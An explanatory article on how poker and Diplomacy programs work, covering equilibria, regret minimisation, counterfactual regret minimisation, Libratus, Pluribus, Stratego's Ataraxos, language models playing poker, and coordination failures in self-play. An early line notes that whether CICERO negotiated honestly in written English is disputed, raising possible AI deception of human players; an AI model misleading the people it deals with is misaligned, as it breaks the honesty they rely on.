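# Equilibrium search and human imitation in poker and Diplomacy agents

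## What do equilibrium, self-play and imitation mean in poker and Diplomacy?

Poker and Diplomacy both involve hidden information, since poker players hide their cards and Diplomacy players hide their plans. Artificial intelligence researchers have long used both games to test strategic reasoning, and programs reached expert level in both between 2017 and 2022. Libratus (2017), from Carnegie Mellon University, and Pluribus (2019), from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professional poker players without learning from any human games. In 2022 Meta, formerly Facebook, presented two Diplomacy agents, Diplodocus and CICERO, which both depend on records of how people play. CICERO also negotiates in written English, and whether it did so honestly is disputed.

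The poker programs differ from the Diplomacy agents because a poker player can do very well while ignoring what people normally do, whereas a Diplomacy player needs allies and has to make sense to them.

### The two games

In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and five public cards are then dealt face up, first three together and then two one at a time. Players bet after receiving their private cards and again after each addition to the table, making four rounds in all. At each turn a player can fold (give up the hand and any chips already in the pot), call (match the last bet) or raise. "No-limit" means that a player can raise by any amount up to all of their chips. If two or more players remain at the end, the best five-card hand wins the pot. A player can also win with poor cards by bluffing, which means betting until the others fold. When Facebook AI (2019)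 presented Pluribus, a program that beat professionals, it explained that bluffing works only in moderation, because opponents would fold to every big bet from a player who never bluffs, and a player who always bluffs is likely to lose a lot of money. Before the deal, two players must put in forced bets called the small blind and the big blind. Researchers usually report winnings in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), the paper on another program that beat professionals, states that in the two-player game someone who folds every hand loses 75 bb/100, and that a professional should aim to win at least 5.

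Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who each command a European power in 1901. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. Each player starts with three or four centres and the same number of units, and a player who controls 18 centres wins outright. There are no dice, and on each turn all players write one order for each of their units and then reveal their orders together. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, convoy an army over water, or support another unit's hold or move. Units of equal strength block each other, so an attack on a defended province needs support. Players can support each other's units, and much of the bargaining is about this support. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an average of 26 valid orders per unit. A player with ten units therefore has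 roughly 26¹⁰ combinations, about 140 trillion, far too many for a program to list.

In full-press Diplomacy a period of negotiation comes before the orders. Players talk in private, two at a time, and no agreement binds anyone, so players can, as Meta AI puts it in its summary of the rules, "misrepresent their plans and double-deal". The talk is plentiful: CICERO sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. No-press Diplomacy drops the messages and leaves players to signal through their moves. Experienced players often finish with a draw, because they combine against whoever comes close to 18 centres. A common scoring rule then divides the win by squared centre counts:

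score of player i = Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²)

where Cᵢ is the number of centres that player i controls. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, the squares are 289, 100 and 49, and the scores are 66%, 23% and 11%. A simple proportional split would have given 50%, 29% and 21%, so the rule favours the leader. The average score across seven players is always one seventh, or 14.3%, and that is the baseline for an agent's results.

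### Policies, equilibria and exploitability

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A policy for rock-paper-scissors is just three numbers, while one for hold'em has to cover every pair of private cards together with every possible sequence of public cards and bets. A value function estimates the score a player can expect from a given position, which lets a program look a few moves ahead instead of playing out every possible continuation. In most modern programs it is a neural network. Gray and colleagues trained one on human Diplomacy games to take a board position and predict each power's final share of the score.

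A best response is a policy that scores highest against the other players' given policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Every finite game has at least one. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If the rules of such a game favour neither side, a player who follows an equilibrium policy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built Pluribus, call this property extremely useful.

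The proof is short. Write u(π, σ) for the first player's average score when she plays π and her opponent plays σ; the opponent's score is −u(π, σ). Let π\* and σ\* form an equilibrium, and let v = u(π\*, σ\*), the value of the game. The opponent cannot gain by leaving σ\*, which means that he cannot push her score below v:

u(π\*, σ) ≥ v for every policy σ

In a balanced game, where both sides have the same options, v is zero. Either player could copy the other's equilibrium policy and score zero on average, so neither can have an equilibrium score below zero. Since the two scores sum to zero, both must be zero. In a single hand of Hold'em, the order of play gives one player an advantage, but the players swap seats after every hand, so the advantage evens out. The guarantee applies only to average results, so a player can still lose a match through bad cards. It also doesn't carry over to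 games with three or more players, such as Diplomacy.

The equilibrium strategy in rock, paper, scissors is to play each move a third of the time, which ties on average against any opponent. In poker, an equilibrium player can win on average because opponents keep choosing actions that lose money against it. Other mistakes lose nothing against an equilibrium policy, but a different opponent can exploit them. For example, someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, ties on average with the equilibrium player but loses to someone who notices the pattern and always plays paper, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter.

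Exploitability measures this weakness as the amount a best-responding opponent can win against a policy beyond the value of the game. For the player with too much rock, it is 0.25 per round. Head-to-head results can hide exploitability. Moravčík and colleagues cite two competition programs, Act1 and Slumbot, that finished within 2 bb/100 of each other in direct play, although Slumbot was 130 bb/100 more exploitable when measured with a method that probes for weaknesses. That method gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because two-player no-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to compute an exact best response.

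General-purpose language models can also be more exploitable than their match losses suggest. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had several of them play 5,000 hands each against a near-equilibrium poker program. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 bb/100. A best response would win at least that much from it, and probably much more. GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first public cards only with its best hands, so an alert opponent could tell from a re-raise that it held one of them.

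### Regret minimisation

Rock-paper-scissors has an obvious equilibrium. For larger games programs approach one by regret minimisation, a form of repeated play in which actions that would have done better in the past become more likely. After each round the program adds to every action's regret the difference between what that action would have scored and what the current policy scored on average:

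R(a) ← R(a) + u(a, opponent's action) − average score of the current policy

The Hedge algorithm then makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its accumulated regret, π(a) ∝ exp(R(a)). *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses this form. For example, in rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. All regrets start at zero. The opponent runs the same procedure on its own regrets and, in this example, draws rock, rock, scissors and scissors. Each triple in the table gives rock, paper and scissors in that order.

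| Round | Policy | Opponent's action | Policy's average score | Regrets after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | rock | 0 | 0, +1, −1 |
| 2 | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | rock | +0.58 | −0.58, +1.42, −2.58 |
| 3 | 0.117, 0.867, 0.016 | scissors | −0.75 | +1.17, +1.17, −1.83 |
| 4 | 0.488, 0.488, 0.024 | scissors | 0 | +2.17, +0.17, −1.83 |

In round 2 the weights are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.718 and exp(−1) = 0.368, which sum to 4.086, so paper gets 2.718/4.086 = 0.665. The opponent's two rocks shift the policy towards paper. The two scissors that follow shift it towards rock, which it would play 87% of the time in round 5. The current policy keeps cycling in response to the opponent, but the average of the policies over all rounds approaches equilibrium. Four rounds are far too few for the average to get close. It is 0.296 rock, 0.588 paper and 0.116 scissors, and an opponent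 who always played scissors would win 0.29 per round against it.

When both players' regrets are small, their average policies are close to an equilibrium. Suppose that after many rounds neither player's largest regret exceeds ε per round, and the first player's average score is A. The first player could then earn at most A + ε by best responding to the second player's average policy, and the second player could earn at most −A + ε by best responding to the first player's. The A's cancel in the sum, so the exploitabilities of the two average policies add up to at most 2ε.

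To make ε shrink, practical versions damp the formula above, which would otherwise react just as sharply in round 10,000 as in round 4. In the Diplodocus paper, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) divide each action's average past score by a "temperature" that falls with the number of rounds. With a temperature of 1/√t in round t, total regret grows in proportion to √t and regret per round falls as 1/√t, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many rounds.

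Many poker and Diplomacy programs use regret matching, a relative of Hedge. It makes probabilities proportional to the regrets themselves, counting negative regrets as zero, and plays at random when no regret is positive. After round 1 in the table, only paper has a positive regret, so regret matching would play paper with certainty in round 2, while Hedge would play it with probability two-thirds. Regret matching has much the same guarantee as Hedge. With more than two players, both algorithms still keep regret low, but they approach a weaker condition called a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action.

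### Self-play and imitation

The rock-paper-scissors table is a very small example of self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. Pluribus started by playing poker at random and improved by learning which actions did better against earlier versions of its own strategy. Self-play doesn't require records of human games and isn't limited by human skill. In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, it also doesn't require knowledge of how people play, because an equilibrium policy doesn't lose on average to anyone.

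An agent loses that safety in games that involve cooperation. Copies of one agent can settle on any convention that works among themselves, including conventions no person uses. For example, Bakhtin and colleagues point out in the Diplodocus paper that an agent trained from scratch in self-play, with a free channel for messages, would almost certainly not end up using English. It could coordinate perfectly with its copies and still be useless to a human partner.

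Researchers build an imitation policy by training a neural network on recorded games to give high probability to the action the human player chose, a method also known as behavioural cloning. Gray and colleagues used 46,148 games from the website webDiplomacy, and their best network predicted about 63% of orders correctly. Such a network learns human conventions without anyone having to list them, but it also learns human mistakes, because training rewards it for matching the recorded move, good or bad. Gray and colleagues reduced this problem by training the policy only on the moves of players with above-average ratings.

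An agent trained to imitate strong players can still play worse than they do. Jacob and colleagues discuss Maia, a family of chess programs trained only to imitate human games on the website Lichess. The weakest versions appear to play better than the people they copy, because individual players' odd blunders average out across many players. The strongest version learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 and plays clearly below their level, except in very fast games where people have little time to think. Strong players calculate ahead, while a network that only predicts the next move does so without explicit calculation. Imitation agents for Go learned from games at top-expert and master level but have not got beyond the middle of the expert range on online servers.

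An agent that is to improve on human play while staying intelligible to people needs some measure of how far it has strayed. The usual choice is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which compares a policy π with a reference policy τ:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / τ(a)), summed over all actions a

Suppose that in some Diplomacy position people support their neighbour 80% of the time and attack him 20% of the time, and that an agent does each half the time. The divergence of the agent's policy from the human one is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.193. An agent that copied the human frequencies would have a divergence of zero, and one that always attacked would have a divergence of ln 5, about 1.61. With the agent's policy first, the divergence is especially large when the agent favours moves that people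 almost never make. If it always chose a move that people make once in a thousand times, the divergence would be ln 1000, about 6.9. piKL, the search algorithm behind Diplodocus and CICERO, subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the expected score, with an imitation policy as the reference.

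## How do Libratus and Pluribus find strong play in poker?

Libratus and Pluribus develop their strategies through calculation and self-play, with no model of human play to stay close to. Their bluffing comes from the same process, although people usually attribute bluffing to nerve and a feel for the opponent. A game small enough to solve by hand shows how calculation can produce bluffs.

### A bluffing game with one bet

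The pot holds 1 chip. One player, the bettor, is equally likely to get a winning or a losing hand, and knows which it is. The other player, the caller, holds a hand that ranks between the two. The bettor can bet 1 chip or check, which means passing without a bet. If the bettor checks, the better hand takes the pot. If the bettor bets, the caller can fold, or call with 1 chip and compare hands.

A bettor who never bluffs does no better than if betting weren't allowed. Every bet means a winning hand, so the caller always folds, and the bettor wins only the pot of 1 in half of the deals, an average of 0.50 per deal.

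Now let a share b of all bets be bluffs. A call wins 2 chips against a bluff (the pot plus the bet) and loses 1 chip against a winning hand. On average it brings

2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1

Folding earns zero, so the caller is indifferent between calling and folding when b = 1/3. The bettor has a winning hand in half of the deals and always bets it. For one bet in three to be a bluff, the bettor must bluff in a quarter of the deals, or with half of the losing hands.

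The caller's frequency follows from the bettor's choice with a losing hand. A check brings zero, while a bluff wins the pot of 1 if the caller folds and loses 1 if the caller calls. If the caller calls a share c of bets, a bluff brings

(1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c

which is zero when c = 1/2. If c were smaller the bettor would bluff every time, and if it were larger, never.

These frequencies form an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. A winning hand earns the bettor 1 when the caller folds and 2 when the caller calls, or 1.50 on average. A losing hand earns zero on average, whether the bettor bluffs or checks. The bettor therefore averages (1.50 + 0)/2 = 0.75, which is 50% more than without bluffing.

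The bluffs themselves earn nothing, but they raise the bettor's average winnings because the caller can no longer fold to every bet and so must sometimes call a winning hand. Bluffing too often loses this gain. If the bettor bluffs with every losing hand, the caller will always call, and the bettor will win 2 half the time and lose 1 half the time, which again averages 0.50. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018), the paper on Libratus, makes the general point that the value of an action depends on the probability with which a player takes it. The calculation makes no reference to misleading anyone, whether or not a bluff counts as deception.

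The same equations work for a bet of any size, written as s times the pot. The caller should call with probability 1/(1 + s), a share s/(1 + 2s) of the bets should be bluffs, and the bettor's average is ½ · (1 + s/(1 + s)). For a bet of twice the pot, the average is 0.83, and two in every five bets are bluffs. A larger bet always earns more in this game because the bettor knows for certain who is ahead. Real players seldom know this, but bets larger than the pot turned out to be worth more than professionals had thought. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, notes that Libratus won with aggressive "overbets" that were not part of top-level play at the time.

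### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Nobody can write out such equations for hold'em. Programs use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) instead, which runs regret matching separately at every decision point. A decision point I consists of everything the player to act can see: their own cards, the public cards and the bets so far. Several situations h look the same from there, one for each hand the opponent might hold. After each round of self-play, the program updates the regret of every action a:

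R(I, a) ← R(I, a) + Σ π₋ᵢ(h) · [u(h, a) − u(h)], summed over all situations h in I

Here u(h, a) is the player's average result from taking action a in situation h and then following the current policies, and u(h) is the average result of following the current policies from h. The weight π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that the cards and the other players' choices lead to h, under the "counterfactual" assumption that player i does everything possible to get there. For the caller in the small game, the weights reflect how often the bettor bets with a losing hand and with a winning one.

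Adding up over all situations takes too long in a large game, so Libratus and Pluribus use Monte Carlo CFR, which samples situations instead. The program deals a random hand and picks one player to learn from it. At that player's decisions it tries every action, and at the opponent's it draws a single action from the opponent's current policy. Likely situations come up more often, so the program doesn't need to weight them by their probability. The table shows three sampled hands of the bluffing game, starting from policies that choose at random.

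| Sampled hand | Result of each action | Regrets afterwards | Learner's next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor learns with a losing hand; the caller folds | bet +1, check 0 | bet +0.5, check −0.5 | always bluff |
| Caller learns, facing a bluff | call +2, fold 0 | call +1, fold −1 | always call |
| Bettor learns with a losing hand; the caller calls | bet −1, check 0 | bet +0.5, check +0.5 | bluff half the time |

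In the first row, the random policy scores 0.5 on average, so betting has a regret of 1 − 0.5. The policy in the third row matches the equilibrium frequency by chance, and the next few hands would move it away again. As in rock-paper-scissors, only the average policy over all rounds converges.

### The blueprint

Two-player no-limit hold'em has too many decision points for any computer to visit each one even once. Libratus therefore begins with an abstraction, a smaller version of the game that leaves out detail in two ways.

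Libratus uses a simplified version of the game, called an abstraction, that limits bet sizes and groups similar hands. Players in this version of hold'em can bet any whole number of dollars up to $20,000, but a $101 bet is hardly different from a $100 bet. The abstraction therefore includes only some sizes, mostly simple fractions or multiples of the pot, which Brown and Sandholm based roughly on the bets earlier poker programs used. Hands are grouped for a similar reason. A king-high flush plays much like a queen-high flush, and treating them as one hand leaves the program less to learn. Libratus keeps all hands separate in the first two betting rounds. In the third, it sorts 55 million possibilities into 2.5 million groups, and in the fourth, it sorts 2.4 billion into 1.25 million, an average of nearly 2,000 per group.

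Monte Carlo CFR then plays this abstract game against itself to produce the blueprint strategy. Libratus's version usually skips actions whose regret is already very negative, which made it about three times as fast. Skipping also improves the policy that all hands in a group share. Training adjusts that policy to suit every hand in the group, and skipping the actions that lead to a situation removes the influence of hands that would never reach it in real play.

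The blueprint is detailed at the start of a hand and rough at the end. On its own, it was no better than the previous leading program, Baby Tartanian8, losing to it by 0.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95% margin of error of 1.5.

### Solving subgames during play

When play reaches the third betting round, or earlier if no further bets are possible, Libratus computes a finer policy for the subgame, which consists of the rest of the hand and all the private cards the players could still hold. From then on, it considers each set of private cards separately.

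Chess programs can solve an endgame without information about how the players reached it. The same approach fails in poker. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains that the best play in one subgame can depend on play in other subgames that were never reached. In the bluffing game, for example, suppose that the caller faces a bet and solves only this last decision, assuming that the bettor bluffs at the equilibrium rate of one bet in three. Calling and folding are then equally good, so "always fold" is a correct answer. But a bettor who notices can bet every hand and take the whole pot each time, for an average of 1 instead of the 0.75 that equilibrium play allows. "Always call" is just as bad, since the bettor can stop bluffing and win 2 with half of the hands. In both cases, the bettor responds to the caller's strategy by changing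 the bluffing rate that the caller assumed was fixed.

Older programs solved subgames on exactly this assumption, that the opponent keeps to the blueprint, and the method is known as unsafe subgame solving. Safe subgame solving adds a condition. For each hand the opponent might hold, the program looks up what that hand would earn under the blueprint. It then solves an enlarged subgame in which the opponent can either play on or take that amount and leave. The program looks for the policy with the best worst-case margin, where

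margin for a hand = its value under the blueprint − its value in the new subgame

In the small game, equilibrium play gives the bettor 1.50 for a bet with a winning hand and 0 for a bluff. If the caller calls with probability c, a bet with a winning hand earns 1 + c and a bluff earns 1 − 2c. The margins, which are the equilibrium values minus these earnings, are 0.5 − c and 2c − 1. The smaller margin is largest at c = 1/2, where both are zero. Calling more often would give winning hands more than 1.50, and calling less often would make bluffs profitable. Maximizing the smaller margin therefore gives the caller the correct frequency, even though the caller is solving only the last decision.

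The blueprint there was already perfect, but in hold'em it is coarse, so a finer solution can often leave the opponent worse off with every hand. Brown and Sandholm prove that if the estimates of what the opponent's hands can earn are off by at most Δ, the method's policy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best policy that differs from the blueprint only in those subgames.

Safe methods had existed for about three years, but they were so cautious that programs using them lost to programs using unsafe ones. Libratus addressed this partly by no longer guarding against hands that a sensible opponent would already have folded. For example, a sensible player immediately folds a seven and a two of different suits, the worst starting hand in the two-player game. Libratus lets an opponent with such a hand gain a little in a subgame, as long as the gain is smaller than the opponent's loss from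 the mistake of not folding earlier.

The researchers measured the effect on simplified versions of poker, small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The program solved a subgame once, at the start of the last betting round. The table gives exploitability in bb/100, where lower is better.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 9.1 | 4.1 | 34.6 |
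| Unsafe subgame solving | 0.6 | 39.7 | 7.9 |
| Safe subgame solving | 2.3 | 1.0 | 7.3 |

The unsafe method did best in one of the three games but increased exploitability almost tenfold in another. The safe method cut exploitability by a factor of more than four in all three. Libratus still uses the unsafe method once per hand, when it first reaches the third round, because it often works well and needs less preparation. After that, Libratus uses the safe method.

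Libratus also uses subgame solving to respond to bets that aren't in its abstraction. If an opponent bet $150 and the abstraction had only $100 and $200, earlier programs rounded the bet to one of those sizes and responded to that instead. Libratus adds the actual bet to the subgame and solves it again. It repeats this for each further unexpected bet, which is why the method is called nested subgame solving. In another small test game, this reduced exploitability from 146.5 bb/100 with rounding to 11.9. With nested solving, Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6.3 bb/100, with a margin of error of 2.8.

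### Overnight repairs and the 2017 match

In the first two betting rounds, Libratus usually follows the blueprint and still rounds the opponent's bets to sizes in it, which leaves gaps in its strategy. During its match against professionals, it recorded which first-round bet sizes they used most and how far these were from the sizes in the blueprint. Each night it picked three and computed an equilibrium response to them, so the professionals' search for weak spots guided its improvements. By morning it could add to the blueprint any responses that had converged well enough. It did not model the players to exploit their mistakes, because a policy that departs from equilibrium to do so becomes exploitable itself.

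The match took place over 20 days in January 2017. Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in the two-player game, played 120,000 hands in total for a prize pool of $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they divided the rest according to their results. Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, almost three times a professional's usual target, for a total of about 17,600 big blinds. It finished ahead of each of the four players.

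Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, which assumes that the hands are independent. This is not strictly true, because both sides adapted from day to day. Their article shows confidence bands but no standard error, though the p-value implies one of about 4 bb/100. It describes no statistical correction for lucky cards, so the precision comes from the number of hands.

### Pluribus and six players

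With six players, CFR is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium, and playing an equilibrium policy does not protect a player from losing on average. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to build a program that beats professionals in practice, without trying to settle what the ideal policy would be.

Pluribus also computes its blueprint with Monte Carlo CFR, but it reduces the influence of the early rounds of self-play, which are nearly random. In ordinary CFR, the first round still has 1% of the influence after 100 rounds. In the early part of training, Pluribus gives round t a weight of t, so the first round's share after T rounds is 2/(T(T + 1)), or 0.02% after 100.

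Search was the harder problem. Libratus always solves to the end of the hand, but with six players there are too many possible continuations to do this for most of the game. Pluribus has to stop partway and estimate the value of each position it reaches. Chess programs do this routinely, but in games with hidden information a position has no fixed value. Brown and Sandholm show why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player picks in secret before the second player picks. A program that looks one move ahead, and assumes that the second player picks each move with equal probability, will value rock, paper and scissors at zero each. By those values, always playing rock is as good as any other policy, but it loses once the opponent switches to paper.

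Pluribus therefore lets each player, itself included, choose among four continuation strategies at the point where its search stops: the blueprint, and versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. A one-sided policy now scores badly in the search, because an opponent can choose a continuation that exploits it. In the rock-paper-scissors example, if the second player could continue with "always paper", always playing rock would be worth −1, and the program would do better by mixing its moves.

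Pluribus also has to avoid revealing its cards through its actions. Before it acts, it computes a policy for every hand it could hold at that point, balances its play across those hands, and then takes the action for the hand it actually has.

Pluribus uses a modified form of unsafe search, which Brown and Sandholm (2019) defend on practical grounds in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. It starts each search from the beginning of the current betting round, keeps its own earlier actions fixed and allows that the other players may already have changed their policies in that round. This reduces the risk of exploitation but does not remove it.

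Stopping early reduces the computing needed, probably by a factor of at least 100,000 according to the researchers. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, which they estimate would cost about $144 in cloud time. During play, Pluribus ran on two processors and took an average of 20 seconds per hand, about half the time professionals need. Libratus used 100 processors, and the Go program AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol.

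### Pluribus against professionals

Pluribus played in two formats, both against people who had each won more than $1 million at poker.

| | Five professionals and one Pluribus | One professional and five copies of Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 13, five at a time | Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias |
| Hands | 10,000 over 12 days | 5,000 each |
| Pluribus's win rate | 4.8 bb/100 | 3.3 bb/100 |
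| Standard error | 2.5 bb/100 | 1.5 bb/100 |
| One-tailed p-value | 0.028 | 0.014 |

These hands were far fewer than Libratus played, and the win rates smaller, so luck had to come out of the results by other means. The researchers used AIVAT, a method that corrects for chance events and for the program's own random choices. Suppose that Pluribus checks or bets with equal probability in some position, and that a rough estimate values a check at 1 and a bet at 3, an average of 2. The random draw picks the bet, and Pluribus goes on to win 10. AIVAT takes off the 1 by which the draw beat the average:

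corrected result = actual result − estimate for the chosen action + average estimate = 10 − 3 + 2 = 9

If the draw had picked the check, AIVAT would have added 1. The corrections cancel out on average even if the estimates are poor, so the method introduces no bias. Good estimates remove much of the noise. AIVAT corrects for the deal of the cards in the same way, but it can't correct for the professionals' choices, since nobody knows the probabilities behind them. According to Brown and Sandholm, AIVAT cuts the variance to about a ninth, the same reduction as playing nine times as many hands.

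The results were still noisy. The players in the first format happened to play 13 more hands than planned, and including those hands would have raised Pluribus's win rate from 4.8 to 5.1 bb/100. The p-values are from one-tailed tests, which check only whether Pluribus was winning. A two-sided 95% interval for the first format would run from about −0.1 to 9.7, just including zero. The second format also favored Pluribus, with a smaller standard error, and two such results together would be unlikely if Pluribus had no edge. The size of that edge is uncertain, and the individual results are even less certain. Elias lost 4.0 bb/100 with a standard error of 2.2, and Ferguson lost 2.5 with a standard error of 2.0.

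The professionals had some help, because they knew which seat was Pluribus's, could take as long as they liked over a decision, and faced a program that never adapted to them. In the first format, they earned between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand depending on how they did.

Neither program learned its strategy from human games. Libratus came closest when it used its opponents' bet sizes to choose what to work on overnight, but it still computed its responses by self-play. Pluribus's play matched some conventional human advice and differed from the rest. It tried opening by just calling the big blind and gradually stopped, as good players advise, except when it was the small blind. But it often started a betting round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call, which players regard as a mistake.

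Self-play plausibly worked so well for six players, even without a guarantee, because poker offers few chances to cooperate. Players can't negotiate or make promises, and the rules forbid them to team up. In a typical hand, most players fold early, which often leaves two whose interests are almost directly opposed. The matches are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because the organisers told the professionals not to collude.

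### Learned value functions and Stratego

DeepStack, which another group developed at the same time as Libratus, uses a neural network as a value function so that it can stop a search early. Because a position's value depends on what the players might hold, the network takes in the probability of each possible hand for both players as well as the cards on the table. The value function lets DeepStack search from the first betting round on, where Libratus relies on its blueprint. To train the network, its makers first solved huge numbers of subgames. ReBeL, which Brown and three colleagues at Facebook published in 2020, instead trained its network in self-play, using search to generate the games it learned from.

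A program can keep a probability for every possible hand in hold'em, where there are 1,326. In Stratego, a board game in which each side sets up 40 pieces without showing the opponent which is which, there are more than 10³³ arrangements. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that this is why poker methods don't carry over. Their program, Ataraxos, learns from self-play alone. It makes large changes to its policy under strong regularisation early in training, then smaller changes under weaker regularisation, which damps the kind of cycling that regret minimisation showed in rock-paper-scissors. A second network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. During a game, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements from this network, plays out its candidate moves in each, and uses the results to adjust its policy for that one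 move.

In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt. *Nature* published the study in its 1 October 2026 issue, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026). Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) cites the researchers' estimate that training DeepNash, Google DeepMind's 2022 Stratego program, would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at current prices. DeepNash had reached the top three on an online platform but had not shown the same dominance over elite players.

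### General language models at the poker table

Chatbots can play poker from a written description of the hand, without calculating an equilibrium. In the benchmark by Provost and colleagues, they played without examples or practice against a program that had beaten Slumbot, a former competition champion, by 19.4 bb/100. GPT-5.3 lost by 16 bb/100, close to the specialists' loss to Libratus, but this doesn't mean it plays as well as they do, because a near-equilibrium program isn't designed to exploit an opponent's habits.

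Other tests have the models play each other. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a two-player hold'em tournament for leading models on Kaggle's Game Arena, a public platform for such contests, with the final leaderboard due on 4 February 2026. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* seats 17 models at ten-player tables for 20,000 hands. These rankings show which model beats the others, but the winner may still be far from strong play. OpenAI's o3 won a five-day tournament of nine chatbots, but TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported that most of the field had trouble with bluffing, the order of play and basic arithmetic.

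*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* found that language models could not compete with traditional poker algorithms. The models relied on rules of thumb, misread facts about the hand, and often took a different action from the one their reasoning had reached. Newer models may do better, as the field has advanced quickly since these tests.

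## Why does equilibrium play fall short among people in Diplomacy?

Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, although its method isn't guaranteed to work with more than two players. The lack of a guarantee matters more in Diplomacy because players have to cooperate, and an agent can find a good way of cooperating that no other player uses.

### Equilibria that don't fit together

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can compute different equilibria without harm. Suppose (π₁, σ₁) and (π₂, σ₂) are both equilibria of a game with value v, and the first player uses π₁ while the second uses σ₂. Her policy guarantees her at least v, and his holds her to at most v, so she scores exactly v. Neither can do better by switching, so π₁ and σ₂ also form an equilibrium.

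This fails with three players, as Brown and Sandholm illustrate with the Lemonade Stand game, in which players simultaneously pick points on a ring and each wants to be as far as possible from any other player. On a ring 12 km long, three players in equilibrium stand 4 km apart, but any rotation of that arrangement is also an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes one separately and takes a place in it, the three points are unrelated. For points picked at random, the average distance to the nearest rival is only 2 km. When presenting Pluribus, Facebook AI said that a player in such a game can lose even with an exact equilibrium strategy.

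Diplomacy is zero-sum across all seven players, since their scores always add up to 100%. Any two players can still both raise their scores by lowering the combined score of the other five, but they have to coordinate to do so.

### Conventions

A game with two actions shows how the need to coordinate affects self-play. Two players each choose left or right, and both score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. "Both left" and "both right" are equally good equilibria. (In a third, both players choose at random and average 0.5.) Suppose everyone in some population always plays left. An imitation policy trained on their games also plays left, and scores 1 among them.

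Self-play has no access to this fact. If two copies of an agent run regret matching, both begin by choosing at random. Should both happen to draw left in the first round, left gets a regret of +0.5 and right −0.5, and from then on both always play left. Should both draw right, they always play right. If they draw different actions, they mismatch once more, their regrets even out, and they are back to choosing at random. Luck therefore decides which convention the agent learns, and its average score among the people who play left is

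½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5

With k equally good conventions instead of two, the average would be 1/k. The agent always scores 1 against its own copies, so its training results look perfect. Bakhtin and colleagues point out in the Diplodocus paper that self-play can do badly with people even given infinite computing power and memory.

Support orders often create this situation in Diplomacy. Say a French army in Burgundy and an Austrian army in Tyrolia both border a German army in Munich. Either can take Munich with the other's support, but if both attack or both give support, neither takes it. A support order must also name the exact move it supports. Two players who have learned different habits about who attacks and who supports will waste their turns, although each habit works well among players who share it.

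### DipNet and the one-against-six test

Researchers usually compare Diplomacy agents by seating one copy of an agent with six copies of another. The baseline for the lone agent is again 14.3%. When the six imitate people, the test measures how well a newcomer does among human-like players, which is the situation any agent faces when it joins a game on a website. Reversing the roles measures how well a human-like player does among the new agents. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) compares this to evolutionary game theory, which studies whether a few newcomers with a different strategy can invade a population. A low score for the lone agent can mean that it plays weakly or that it doesn't share the others' conventions, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

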